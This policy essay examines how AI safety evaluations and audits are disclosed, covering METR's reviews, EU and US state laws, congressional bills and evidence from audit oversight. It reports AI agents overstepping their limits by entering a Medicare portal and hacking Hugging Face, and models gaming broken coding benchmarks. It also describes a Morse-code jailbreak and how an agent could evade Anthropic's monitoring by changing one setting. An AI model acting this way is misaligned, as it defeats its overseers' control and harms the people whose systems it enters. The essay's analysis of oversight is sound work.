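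That statement is valuable because readers can compare the findings with the limits on the investigation. They can rely heavily on the report for whether agents collaborated in the attack, and they can see why it doesn't cover whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. The terms of access contained no technical secrets, and OpenAI could agree to publish them before anybody knew what the investigators would find.

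### What outsiders get from each kind of check

"Published audit" in this table means that the auditor publishes its conclusion and main reasons, while much of the evidence stays confidential.

| | Committee briefing | Government test | Confidential audit | Published audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Often thin, unless the committee calls in experts | Strong on testing, sometimes with secret knowledge of threats | Strong, if the auditor employs the right specialists | Same, and other experts can criticise the reasoning |
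| Access | What the company or agency shows, unless the committee compels more | The model, and some of the company's own results | Records, staff and unreleased models, within the contract | Same, though companies may share less if they fear publication |
| Independence | No need to please the company, but party loyalty can interfere | Usually no commercial tie, but officials may want the technology to succeed | The company usually chooses the auditor and can refuse it future access | Same pressures, but readers may notice a soft report |
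| Power to act | Subpoenas, budgets and laws, with enough votes | Depends on the officials above the testers | Can object privately or resign | Can alert people who have the power to act |
| What outsiders see | That a briefing took place, and perhaps a remark | Anything from nothing to detailed results | At most, that an audit took place | The conclusion, the disagreements and the limits on access |

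An audit is usually much better than a briefing at finding problems, but outsiders get little of the benefit if its conclusion is secret. If the auditor misses one unsafe system in five, a favourable published report should raise an outsider's confidence that the system is safe from 80% to 95%. If she learns only that an audit took place and that the deployment went ahead, she has to guess how the company responds to unfavourable reports. If it cancels one in four deployments that receive an unfavourable report, unsafe systems would still go ahead 80% of the time, and her confidence should rise only to 83%. The weak committee oversight considered earlier would raise it to 81.5%.

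The unravelling argument implies that a secret verdict could even count against a company that was free to publish it. The verdict itself is rarely sensitive. In May, for example, METR published roughly "we found the evidence inadequate" about Anthropic, which is of little use to an adversary.

### Nobody elected the auditors

Unlike a legislative committee, METR has no mandate from voters, and citizens can't remove its staff if they dislike its judgement. It has access because the companies invited it. Someone who cares about democratic control could reasonably prefer a committee that understands less but answers to the public.

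METR can say whether the evidence shows that a risk is very low. But whether a country should accept a very low risk of catastrophe in exchange for a more capable military is a political question that an auditor has no special right to answer. This is a good reason not to let auditors decide which risks are acceptable. Brundage and colleagues similarly treat auditing as a complement to regulation, which has to supply at least some of the standards that auditors apply.

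Auditors can't avoid political judgements entirely. METR assessed whether Anthropic's redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency, though nobody had given METR authority to speak for society. Because METR published its criteria and conclusion, people who weigh those interests differently can at least argue with its judgement, which they couldn't do if it had reported only to Anthropic's board.

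A committee could also combine its authority with an auditor's expertise by choosing the auditor, setting the questions and receiving the full report, while the public sees the conclusion. The company could no longer shop for a friendly auditor, though the majority party might be tempted to do the same. The GAO already works for Congress in much this way, but its chatbot tests used only publicly available products.

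An audit of whether the agreed limits on use are followed may work only with a legislature's authority. An auditor hired by OpenAI could check whether the company's filters work, but couldn't make the Pentagon open its records of what analysts asked the model to do. A committee with the power to demand those records could send an auditor with a security clearance to read them.

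## What must developers show the public, and what only the authorities?

OpenAI chose which clauses of its Pentagon contract to publish, and Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review. The European Union and three American states now have laws that take some of these choices away from developers. But under these laws, much of the information goes only to officials.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet those duties. In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, the third state law,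 adds a compulsory yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What must be produced | Who receives it | What must be published | What may be redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: a Safety and Security Model Report | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary, but only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks | From the summary, anything that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
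| EU: reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically | Officials must protect confidential information |
| All three states: a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Everyone | The framework | Trade secrets, and whatever cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws require |
| All three states: a transparency report for each new model | Everyone | The report, including summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same |
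| All three states: summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of models | A state office | Nothing | Public-records laws don't apply |
| All three states: reports of critical safety incidents | A state office, and in Illinois also the attorney general | Anonymised totals in a yearly state report | The state must leave out secrets and anything that would endanger security |
| Illinois: a yearly audit report, from 2028 | Everyone, including the state | A summary and the report itself | The same as for the framework |

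### What Brussels sees

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not their safety results. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks" (risks of large-scale harm, such as helping people make biological weapons) and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Under the Code, the developer puts its safety case in the Model Report, which describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, documents the tests and safeguards, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer should give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

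The public is entitled to much less. A company that signed the Code publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the company first judges what is necessary. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. If no summary appears, an outsider can't tell whether the company had a legitimate reason or ignored the Code. This uncertainty lets companies conceal bad results, much as classification does.

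Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to check what it receives. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. A company therefore has much more reason to be honest with the Commission than with a congressional committee that has invited it to an informal meeting.

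But Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests, so the Commission may know much that it can't disclose. Outsiders would notice if it forced a popular model off the market, but they might never hear about a fault that the Commission found and the developer fixed.

### What the American states see

The state laws require publication whether or not the developer thinks it necessary. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Europeans can read these summaries too, so they may learn more about a model's safety through California's law than through the EU's.

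Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording of the two laws differs slightly, however. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, according to CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A regulator could use that difference to reject a vague document.

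The results can still be brief. None of the three laws specifies how many tests a summary must cover or requires the developer to describe the test conditions. A developer might comply by writing only "We tested for help with biological weapons and the model stayed below our threshold." Illinois requires machine-readable summaries to help people verify claims about models, but the format won't help much if a summary contains no figures.

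A developer can meet the requirement with an ordinary system card, so for some companies the laws mainly make an existing practice compulsory. A company that stops publishing a card after a bad result would now be breaking the law. The New York legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information.

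Developers can redact what they publish, but they must keep the original for five years and, as far as security allows, describe what kind of material they removed and why. An early version of the New York law would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act doesn't explicitly grant that access, so state officials may at first see only the redacted version that the public sees.

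The public has a much harder time learning about models that a company uses only internally. A large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. But a model can do damage before it is released. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The New York and Illinois provisions aren't limited to public statements, so they could arguably cover a lie told in a closed briefing. But the attorney general would have to find out about the lie, and the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million in any of the three states.

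### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days later. The incident then became public, and a hearing followed in October.

Some of the delay before 10 September could be innocent if OpenAI took a long time to discover what its agent had done. Telling a government before the public can also be justified, because officials need time to close a weakness before other attackers hear of it. Both reasons justify only a limited delay. Until the public disclosure, a patient who used the portal couldn't ask whether the agent had seen her records, or why the notice had taken so long. A statement that "the government has been informed" would have been true from 10 September, but it wouldn't have answered either question.

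The American state laws probably wouldn't have closed this gap, even if all three had been in force, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. It has to involve death or injury from stolen model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent could enter a health portal without permission and fall far short of these thresholds.

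If the incident had qualified anyway, New York and Illinois would have given the developer 72 hours to report it, starting when it had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. California allows 15 days. The report would have gone to an American state office, with no requirement to tell the foreign government whose system was involved. It would have been exempt from public-records laws, and the state would include the incident only in the anonymised totals it publishes each year. New York's first yearly publication is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. An Australian reading those totals might learn only that some developer had reported one incident.

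Australian privacy law can require an organisation that holds personal information to warn people about a breach likely to cause them serious harm. For the portal, that duty would fall mainly on the Australian authorities, not OpenAI. So once a developer has told a government about a breach, the government may have to decide when to tell the public, even though disclosure could embarrass it over its own security.

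Employees who know about a problem face similar limits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. Its protections don't mention journalists. An employee who thinks officials are ignoring her warning would have to rely on other laws for protection if she went public.

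### Illinois publishes the audit report itself

The yearly audit is "a significant new obligation with no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The obligation begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large developer, whichever is later.

Unusually, overseers and the public get nearly the same version of an audit report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must put a high-level summary and a copy of it on its website, with "appropriate redactions". It also sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask to see the report, the act again gives them a redacted version.

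The auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the audit was done. The lead auditor signs the result. Readers should therefore be able to learn that an auditor disagreed with a company, which a confidential audit might never reveal. The company has no veto, but it makes the redactions.

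The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted originals of published documents. But the company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and can restrict note-taking. The act bars financial interests between the two and any payment that depends on the audit's result, but it lets the company choose the auditor.

The act also limits what a favourable audit report can show. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that requires the framework and the transparency reports, among other things. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or decide whether its risks are acceptable. Suppose a developer's framework permits the release of any model that fails fewer than a third of its safety tests. If the developer follows that rule, it could pass the audit with a model that most people would consider dangerous.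 A reader would have to compare the audit report with the framework to notice this, though both will be on the same website.

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR also judged whether the evidence supported the company's conclusion about risk. The Illinois act does not prevent auditors from doing the same. Auditors will have seen the full text, so they could also usefully say, as METR did, whether the redactions hide anything important.

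### Military and national security use

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to civilians still has to meet its duties under the Act for that model. But the Act wouldn't tell the public what a defence ministry does with the model.

The state laws instead exempt "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's public report on a model can therefore leave out the risk of the Pentagon lawfully using it in a way that kills many people. The exemption applies only if the activity is lawful, and outsiders may be unable to establish that for a classified programme.

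A transparency report must list a model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on use. OpenAI's promise that the Pentagon won't use its models for domestic surveillance is a term in one customer's contract, so it probably isn't "generally applicable". Even illegal mass surveillance might not qualify as a catastrophic risk, because it can happen without killing anyone or destroying property. So none of the three state laws seems to require OpenAI to publish the evidence people asked for in March.

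The rules are less clear when a developer adapts a model for a classified network. The Illinois and New York laws require a new transparency report when a developer makes a "substantially modified" model available to a third party, and they don't explicitly exclude federal agencies. A version trained to refuse much less often might count as substantially modified. But the developer could redact the report on national security grounds or because federal secrecy law required it, and the federal government would probably resist any state that asked for more.

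### The White House accord

In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk of xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, replied in October that profit and competition put too much pressure on companies for self-policing to work.

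*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the president's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Neither its account of the deadline nor AP's account of the accord mentions any requirement to publish the auditors' findings, and a voluntary accord couldn't legally compel publication. Several companies may be able to announce in January that they have an external auditor, but outsiders would learn little from that alone.

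The companies could still choose to be more open. They are negotiating with auditors now, a year before Illinois requires them to, and the contracts could give auditors the right to publish. A company that signs a contract without that right will find it harder to argue later that the auditor's silence is reassuring.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier models. Hashim and colleagues say all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who does the checking and, judging by the available descriptions of their terms, on what outsiders would learn.

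The FRONTIER Act has the clearest provisions for public disclosure. The version introduced in July would make companies publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the duties, which include publishing model cards, would vary with the size of the developer. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since revised it. According to Politico's reporting, summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would broaden the incident-reporting duty. It would also require disclosure, possibly only to the regulator, and audits when a company relies on AI systems to build their own successors (recursive self-improvement).

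Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require a licence before a company could release an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do the verification. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release and before internal use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but they describe its power over companies and mention no right for the public to read the evaluators' results under either SAFE or MONITOR.

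Either bill could make deployments safer even if nothing were published. As with government testing, how much a model's release should reassure outsiders would depend on how often officials refuse approval and why. Outsiders would learn very little from approvals for internal use, since they usually can't see when a company starts using a model internally. SAFE's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

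AP reported that lawmakers hadn't agreed on which ideas to adopt or whether federal rules should override state ones. Those decisions will affect how much the public sees. According to Saxena, Trahan's office had said the original package would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The current versions of all three bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

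A federal law could reduce what Illinois publishes. The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The federal rules must require incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, but the act doesn't list publication among the conditions. State officials could reasonably insist that a confidential audit isn't equivalent to a public one. If they didn't, developers could replace the public audit with a confidential federal one without Congress overriding the state law.

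## What does publishing evaluation and audit results achieve?

If a confidential federal audit replaced the public one in Illinois, how much outsiders would lose depends on what publication achieves. Supporters of publication argue that it lets other experts find errors, lets customers compare developers, and pushes firms to improve. They also argue that developers owe an explanation to the people who bear the risk. The evidence for these arguments varies a lot in quality, and much of it comes from outside AI.

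### Finding errors

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from real software projects. A model receives a request, such as a bug report, and changes the code. Hidden tests then check whether it succeeded. Developers soon reported scores on it for most new models, and OpenAI also used it in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI warned that such evaluations needed careful checking because they could underestimate or overestimate what a model can do.

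OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. It explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that models had increasingly seen the problems in training. It had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI.

The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. A contributor to the discussion audited the whole benchmark and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. For example, some tests required the exact name the original programmers had given a piece of code, which a model could only guess or remember. The contributor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

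In July, OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total). Five experienced engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

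The errors change what the scores mean. In eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, but a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score only about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed some broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. Models may also have copied answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

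If Scale AI had published only the scores, outsiders would have seen rapid progress but could not have known that a hidden test required a name the instructions never mentioned. Reviewers needed the instructions, tests and reference solutions to find that out. SWE-bench Pro also includes tasks from private code, but OpenAI's figures cover only the public tasks, so outsiders still don't know how many of the private ones are broken.

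A hired auditor could plausibly have found the same flaws under confidentiality, since METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence while bound by a confidentiality agreement. Suppose a hired auditor has a 60% chance of noticing a particular flaw, and each outsider who checks has a 10% chance. Nine outsiders working independently would do about as well as the auditor, and 20 would have an 88% chance of finding the flaw. But publication helps only if people look, and most safety reports probably don't attract 20 careful readers.

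Outsiders can also persist when a test's owner ignores them. The LessWrong contributor could post the results after the maintainers failed to reply, but a confidential auditor might have had to stop there. OpenAI has a stake in its review because the benchmark ranks its models against its competitors', but anyone who suspects its motives can check the public tasks.

### Comparing developers

To compare two developers, a customer needs results from the same test under the same conditions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tests all models in a uniform setup and publishes the results on a dashboard. Unfortunately, it adopted SWE-bench Pro as one of its tests, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. A broken task that every model fails doesn't affect the ranking, but a task that models can solve from memory favours whichever model saw the answer in training.

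Better evidence on whether customers use published comparisons comes from financial auditing. Until the early 2000s, each American audit firm chose another firm to review it every three years. The published review gave an overall opinion and described any weaknesses in the firm's quality control, meaning its systems for ensuring good audits. Critics thought the reviewers were too friendly. In December 2001, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents about its client Enron.

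Congress responded by creating an independent regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The firms can't choose its inspectors. But the public part of a PCAOB report lists only faults in particular audits. It gives no overall rating, and the PCAOB initially withholds its criticisms of the firm's quality control.

*Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) tested whether clients found these reports useful by checking whether firms with worse reports lost market share. Across 545 reports, the number of faults didn't predict later changes in market share, even after adjusting for the number expected at each firm. Under the old system, firms with clean reviews had gained clients and firms with bad reviews had lost them. Lennox and Pittman attributed the difference to the PCAOB not publishing its overall opinions and quality control criticisms. They concluded that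 outsiders knew less about audit firms under the new system, although the inspectors were more independent.

However, the market share results show only which reports clients used, not which were more accurate, and clients may have relied on the less accurate ones. Lennox and Pittman cite another study in which faults published by the PCAOB were associated with lower-quality company accounts, while the old reviews had no significant association with account quality.

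An AI regulator could easily repeat the PCAOB's mistake by publishing a list of individual faults without saying how serious they are or how companies compare. The GAO's chatbot report had a similar limitation because it didn't name the platforms.

### Do firms improve when findings carry their name?

The PCAOB's secrecy rule lets researchers study the effects of publishing criticisms of audit firms. Under *15 USC 7214*, the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems to the regulator's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise it can publish them as Part II of the inspection report. Researchers can compare a firm's clients, fees and audits before and after the deadline or the release.

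The accounting researcher Albert Nagy reported in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the release of Part II, which suggested that clients learned something new from it. *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information* (Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich, 2018) compared changes in market share at firms with and without a release. After controlling for the previous year's change, it found no evidence that clients reacted to publication. Firms with criticisms of their audit work had already lost market share after Part I came out, and firms with criticisms of their management lost it between the 12-month deadline and the release of Part II.

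Clients therefore seem to have learned of the problems before the public did. Buslepp and colleagues' results don't establish how, but a large company can ask its auditor for information and hire another if the auditor refuses, which an ordinary shareholder can't easily do. So publication may matter most to people without bargaining power, and a study of clients' behaviour won't measure the benefit to them.

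*No news is bad news* (Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau, 2018) examines the large firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. It measures changes from the earliest date on which the PCAOB could have published Part II, often years before the actual release. After that date, the firms' fees eventually fell, and the quality of their clients' accounts improved, as measured by unusual accounting adjustments and later corrections. Fees rose again three years after the actual release. These results suggest that the threat of publication can improve a firm's work, though firms might have made some of the improvements anyway because inspectors had told them what was wrong.

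Publication can also hurt a firm without producing any visible improvement. The PCAOB publicly disciplined Deloitte in December 2007. Over the next three years, Deloitte became worse at keeping and attracting clients than the other three "Big Four" audit firms, and its fees grew more slowly, according to *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs* (2015). But the paper found little or no evidence that Deloitte's audit quality had changed. Its measures might have been too crude to detect an improvement, or the bad publicity might have hurt Deloitte's business without improving its audits.

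Some small firms left the market instead of improving. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports*, which examined 158 published reports from 2004 to 2012, found that the number of quality control faults influenced whether small firms gave up their PCAOB registration. Average quality could rise if the worst firms leave. But an AI developer that dislikes a voluntary tester's reports could refuse further tests and keep selling its models.

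The threat of publication also weakens if it takes too long to carry out. In March 2025, the PCAOB published criticisms of Ernst & Young (EY) from its 2020 inspection cycle, as Soyoung Ho (2025) reported in *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row*. Even the 12 months that the law allows to fix problems would be too long for many AI models, which a developer may have replaced by then. A regulator copying this arrangement would need to set a much shorter deadline and publish promptly when a developer missed it.

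### The restaurant grades

Researchers who favour disclosure often cite restaurants in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and the county government responded by requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window. The county already inspected restaurants, so the main change was that customers could see the results.

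*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) estimated that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, hygiene scores had no effect on a restaurant's revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Restaurants in cities where display was voluntary responded almost as strongly, though Jin and Leslie warned that these restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

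Inspectors might have started to grade more generously once a bad grade could drive customers away, so Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to check that kitchens had really become cleaner. They compared admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders. They estimated that the cards had cut food-related admissions by 20%.

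Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found a serious problem with that estimate. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, but a large salmonella outbreak had peaked in Southern California in 1994, so infections would have fallen faster there than in the north even without the cards. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found nearly the same apparent effect. When they also corrected a restriction in the original statistical model and counted another common infection, the estimated effect of compulsory grading over the original period shrank to roughly 10%, with a margin of error that included zero.

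In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) said that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removed the effect, and that such spillovers would also undermine the original method. Ho and colleagues' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the fall in counties that never introduced the cards.

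Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the effects on revenue or inspection scores, and customers may well have responded to the cards. But without the hospital result, it is much harder to rule out that scores rose partly because inspectors became more generous.

In the PCAOB's latest reports, the number of serious faults reported at the Big Four audit firms fell so sharply that the odds of this happening by chance were 1 in 14,000, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the firms improved or the inspectors became more lenient, because the PCAOB hasn't explained the change. An AI testing body that publishes a rising pass rate should therefore also publish any changes to its tests and standards, or outsiders won't know whether the models became safer.

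Outsiders did correct a published finding in the restaurant dispute, but it took them nearly 15 years. By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators had cited the hospital result in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Hospital records were hard to obtain, and Ho's team looked closely only because they were planning their own experiment. AI developers shouldn't assume that a published result is correct just because nobody has challenged it yet.

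### Reasons for people who bear the risk

Developers may have a duty to publish even if publication doesn't make firms much safer. On this view, a company or ministry that exposes people to a risk owes them an explanation, whether or not they can use it. Brundage and colleagues observe that the people most affected by frontier AI have little ability to "scrutinize or contest" its effects on them. J. Robert Brown, then a PCAOB board member, made a similar argument about audit firms, writing that "transparency is an essential element of accountability".

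The duty seems strongest when people can't avoid the risk. Customers who dislike a chatbot's safety record can stop using it, but a traveller can't opt out of a ministry's model that wrongly identifies them as a suspect, and may never learn that a model was involved.

Voters can reasonably delegate the weighing of safety evidence to legislators, as they already do with secret military plans, and most would never read a test report. This is the most serious objection to the case for publishing results. But voters still have to judge at the next election whether their representatives did this job well, and they can't if they never learn what those representatives knew or decided. Delegation also doesn't help foreigners, who didn't elect anyone at the briefing.

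But an explanation needn't include all the evidence. A patient considering an operation doesn't need to see the surgeon's records, though she does need to know why the surgeon recommends it and how likely it is to kill her. For an AI deployment, people would need to know what could go wrong, how likely the testers think it is, who accepted the risk, and what benefit they expected. Officials could usually explain this in general terms without telling an attacker how to defeat a safeguard. In some military cases, even the purpose of the deployment might have to stay secret for a while.

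### Does publication create trust?

Published results can help an outsider judge which AI models to trust. If she already has a realistic view of the models, the results shouldn't make her more trusting on average, though companies and officials often say that openness builds trust. Suppose that 80 out of 100 models are safe, and that a test passes 95% of the safe models and 40% of the unsafe ones. Without the results, she should be 80% confident in each model. With them, she should be 90% confident in the 84 models that pass and 25% confident in the 16 that fail. Her average confidence across all 100 models is still 80%, but it is now higher for the safe models than for the unsafe ones.

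Her average confidence would rise if publication led developers to make safer models, or if she had been too suspicious before. It could also fall for good reason. In the laboratory game described earlier, many people were too trusting when the other side disclosed nothing. If the public makes the same mistake about AI companies, publishing bad results would reduce its trust to a more sensible level.

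Trust can also fall for bad reasons. If only one developer publishes its failures, customers may switch to rivals whose models fail just as often. Requiring every developer to publish the same kinds of results would reduce that problem. Testers can also state how many attempts they made, so that readers don't treat a difference of one or two failures as meaningful.

Some evidence from finance suggests that oversight can increase trust even when part of the findings stays secret. *Public Audit Oversight*, a study of the PCAOB's introduction, measured how strongly investors reacted to companies' earnings announcements. Investors should react more strongly to figures they believe, whether the news is good or bad. The new regime reached different companies at different times, and the study used these differences in timing to show that reactions became stronger after oversight began.

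Investors' stronger reactions are a point in favour of private assurance. Clients seem to have learned little from the PCAOB's early reports, so much of the extra credibility probably came from investors knowing that competent people were checking the auditors. But investors also knew who the inspectors were, that they would visit every large audit firm each year, and that the PCAOB could punish a firm publicly. The PCAOB published part of every inspection report. The closed AI briefings of 2026 gave outsiders almost none of this information.

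## What harm can publishing the results do?

Publishing the results of a safety evaluation could help attackers, spoil the test, give away trade secrets, make people less frank, mislead readers or tempt developers to optimize for a score. Most of these risks come from a few kinds of detail, but companies and agencies sometimes use the risks to justify publishing nothing.

| Information | Main danger in publishing it | What testers could publish instead |
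|---|---|---|
| Working methods for defeating a safeguard | Attackers can copy them | The number of attempts and successes |
| Weaknesses that nobody has repaired | Attackers can exploit them | How many there are and how serious, with details after the repair |
| Test questions still in use | Developers can train models on the answers | A description and a few examples, with the rest once the test is retired |
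| That a test took place, who ran it and what it covered | Usually little, though a gap in coverage can be a clue | The same facts, with any gaps described in general terms |
| The conclusion | Readers may misunderstand it, and the developer may lose business | The conclusion along with the limits of the test |
| The auditor's reservations | A very specific one may point to a weakness | The concern, without the steps for exploiting it |

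### Helping attackers

An information hazard is harm that can result from publishing true information. With AI models, even a one-line description of a flaw can be hazardous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Anyone who reads that sentence knows how to repeat the attack, so testers who found such a flaw would have to keep it secret until the developer fixed it.

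Weaknesses in a company's internal controls can be just as easy to exploit. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could avoid it by changing a single setting. The attacker here could be the model itself, and if a report describing an unrepaired flaw is published, a later model might learn about the flaw from its training data.

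Publishing test methods is generally more hazardous than publishing results. *The Singapore Consensus* says rivals could cooperate on some research into testing for dangerous abilities, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add that a test of hacking skills may contain harmful information, and that details of a model's safeguards can help people bypass them.

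Delay and redaction can prevent much of this harm. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair it before they publish. A similar deadline for AI would stop a developer from citing an unrepaired flaw to withhold results indefinitely. But some attack techniques work on many models, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so testers may have to keep those techniques secret for much longer. They could still report how often the techniques worked. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive material that isn't central to the results.

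Even a conclusion published without details can occasionally help an attacker. If he reads that "the safeguards failed in every trial", he learns that an attack is worth trying. But if the model is on sale, he can find that out for himself, as the GAO's investigators did in less than 12 hours. The concern is more serious for a model he can't access.

### Tests that lose their value

Published test questions can end up in training data, as those in SWE-bench Verified did, and a model may then just be reproducing memorized answers. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which impressed researchers by writing code to draw a unicorn. This looks less impressive because people had already posted code for many similar animal drawings online.

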